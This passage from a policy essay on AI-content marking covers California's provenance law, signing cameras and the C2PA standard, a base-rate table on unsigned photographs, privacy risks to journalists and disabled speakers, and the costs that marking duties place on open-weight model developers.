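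Klyman and DiResta recommended in 2024 that governments regulate harms directly instead of relying on watermarks. This works best where nearly everyone agrees on what the harm is. Fraud, for example, is illegal everywhere, with or without AI. Political deception is much harder to regulate, because a law has to separate lies from satire and mistaken opinion. The Californian committee reports that legal challenges have blocked two of the state's three recent laws on election deepfakes. The remaining law requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material, so it doesn't help with an anonymous fake.

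### Signing photographs when people take them

Regulators could also help people prove that real pictures are real, instead of trying to mark every fake. This approach needs no cooperation from anyone who makes or runs a generator.

A signing camera keeps a private key in a protected chip. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera attaches a signed record of details such as the time and the camera model before the file leaves the device. Editing software that supports the standard can then add a signed entry for each change, so a newspaper's readers can trace a cropped picture back to the camera.

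Such a record would help when the minister dismisses a genuine bribery photograph as AI-generated. The Californian committee warns that someone can feed a real picture into a generator and get back an almost identical copy with an AI mark. A photographer who still has the signed original can easily expose this trick.

A camera's signature shows only that the camera took the picture. Someone can photograph a fake on a good screen and get a valid signature, unless the camera also records depth or other evidence of a real scene. Cameras can also have flaws. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a user found a way to make a Z6 III sign a picture that hadn't come from that camera.

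Camera makers have been slow to adopt built-in signing of photographs. Leica sold the first camera with this feature in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon followed with models mostly for professionals. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, automatically signs photographs from its standard camera app, which matters more because most people take pictures with a phone. *Content Credentials*, guidance published by the US Department of Defense in January 2025, says that success depends on secure and widespread adoption.

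California's rule should speed this up. Where technically feasible, devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028 must by default embed a record of the manufacturer, the device and the time. If people replace their phones every four years, about a quarter of the phones in use would comply after one year and nearly all after four.

A signature on a picture is useful however few cameras add one. Drawing conclusions from a *missing* signature is a different matter. Take the earlier example of 10,000 images, with 5,000 real photographs, 490 harmless AI images without a mark and 90 deceptive ones without a mark:

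| Real photographs with a signature | Images with neither a signature nor a mark | AI-made share of these | Deceptive share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,580 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3,080 | 19% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 1,080 | 54% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 630 | 92% | 14% |

If 50 per cent of real photographs were signed, a viewer who distrusted every picture with neither a signature nor an AI mark would wrongly distrust four real photographs for each AI image. Even if 99 per cent were signed, most of the distrusted pictures would be harmless AI images. The remaining unsigned photographs would also come disproportionately from people who had old phones or had turned signing off for a good reason.

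That reason is often privacy. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a report by WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. WITNESS imagines a documentary filmmaker whose editing software asks for her name during installation and, by default, attaches it to every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. The clip still carries her name because she never opened the advanced settings, where she could have turned this off.

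WITNESS also worries that a government could require journalists to register before they can publish material with valid credentials. The C2PA standard wouldn't have to change, because it already allows a record to include the author's identity, though it doesn't require it. Viewers could be tracked too, since a service that checks a picture can record who requested the check.

California's law avoids some of these dangers. The record it requires from cameras doesn't include the photographer's name. AI developers must offer tools for checking content, but these tools can't show a person's personal information without their consent, or keep more data about users than the law strictly requires. But the law doesn't stop an editing program from adding a name by default, as in the filmmaker's case. Regulators who promote signing should require software to leave identity out unless the user adds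 it, and let people remove the whole record.

Camera signing needs less enforcement than marking fakes, because a photographer who wants people to believe a picture benefits from the signature, whereas a deceiver loses from a mark. Chilean shops have a similar incentive to ask their suppliers for receipts, which lower the shops' own tax bills. But camera signing does not stop a person at home from making a fake, or help anyone recognise it.

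### What burdens on open models cost

Some critics think regulators should put no pressure on open-weight models, or much less than California does. They object partly to the cost and partly to how little the public gets in return.

Klyman and DiResta warned that requiring watermarks for all models could restrict how other developers adapt them, and they consider such adaptation a major source of innovation. A student who fine-tunes an image model and posts the result is now a covered provider in California, with the same basic duties as Google. If legal advice and testing cost $20,000 a year, compliance would cost two cents per user for a service with a million users and $20 per user for a model with a thousand. The Act does let small developers send users to someone else's checking tool, which removes one of the larger expenses.

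Developers worry most about California's duty to revoke licences. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking the state to drop it, arguing that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy that GitHub had misunderstood how these licences work, and that the generators in question aren't free software anyway. WITNESS (2026) found his analysis persuasive.

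The final law partly accepts GitHub's position, since a developer can now send a notice instead of ending the licence. A licensee that ignores the notice must still stop using every copy, which open-source licences were never designed to enforce. Black Forest Labs didn't want responsibility for what other people do with its models, and TechNet, a trade association, made a similar complaint about the June draft. Black Forest Labs has signed the EU's Code, so its objection was not to marking itself.

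Marks can also reduce users' privacy. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS may speak through an AI voice. A mark would label their own words as synthetic and might reveal that they are disabled. The legislature exempted assistive technology until 2029. After that, the hidden mark must indicate whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology, so it will disclose more or less what the group wanted to keep private.

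Many people run a model at home so that no company can read their prompts. If repositories remove models that don't mark their output, and the remaining models work less well, some of these people will go back to hosted services. Honest users will then lose privacy, while people who want to deceive can keep using the copies they already have.

These objections apply more strongly to some measures than others. Putting a default mark in a new image model takes little work, would catch some casual fakes and wouldn't prevent anyone from studying or adapting the model. Making repositories liable for every unmarked model they know about is much more burdensome, and there is little evidence that it would reduce deception. Rules for large hosts and platforms compare well with both, because those companies already have the staff and access they need, and the same rules stop ordinary content from losing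 its marks.

To mark what people make at home, a regulator would have to control their computers. Operating systems or graphics cards would need to recognise an image generator and refuse to run it without its marking code, and owners could no longer be allowed to install whatever software they like. This would affect everyone who owns a computer, including the many who never generate anything, and an old PC without the restriction could still run an unmarked generator. Without that control, regulators can act before someone downloads a model or after they upload its output. Neither approach would reach someone who downloaded a model last year and sends the output by email.
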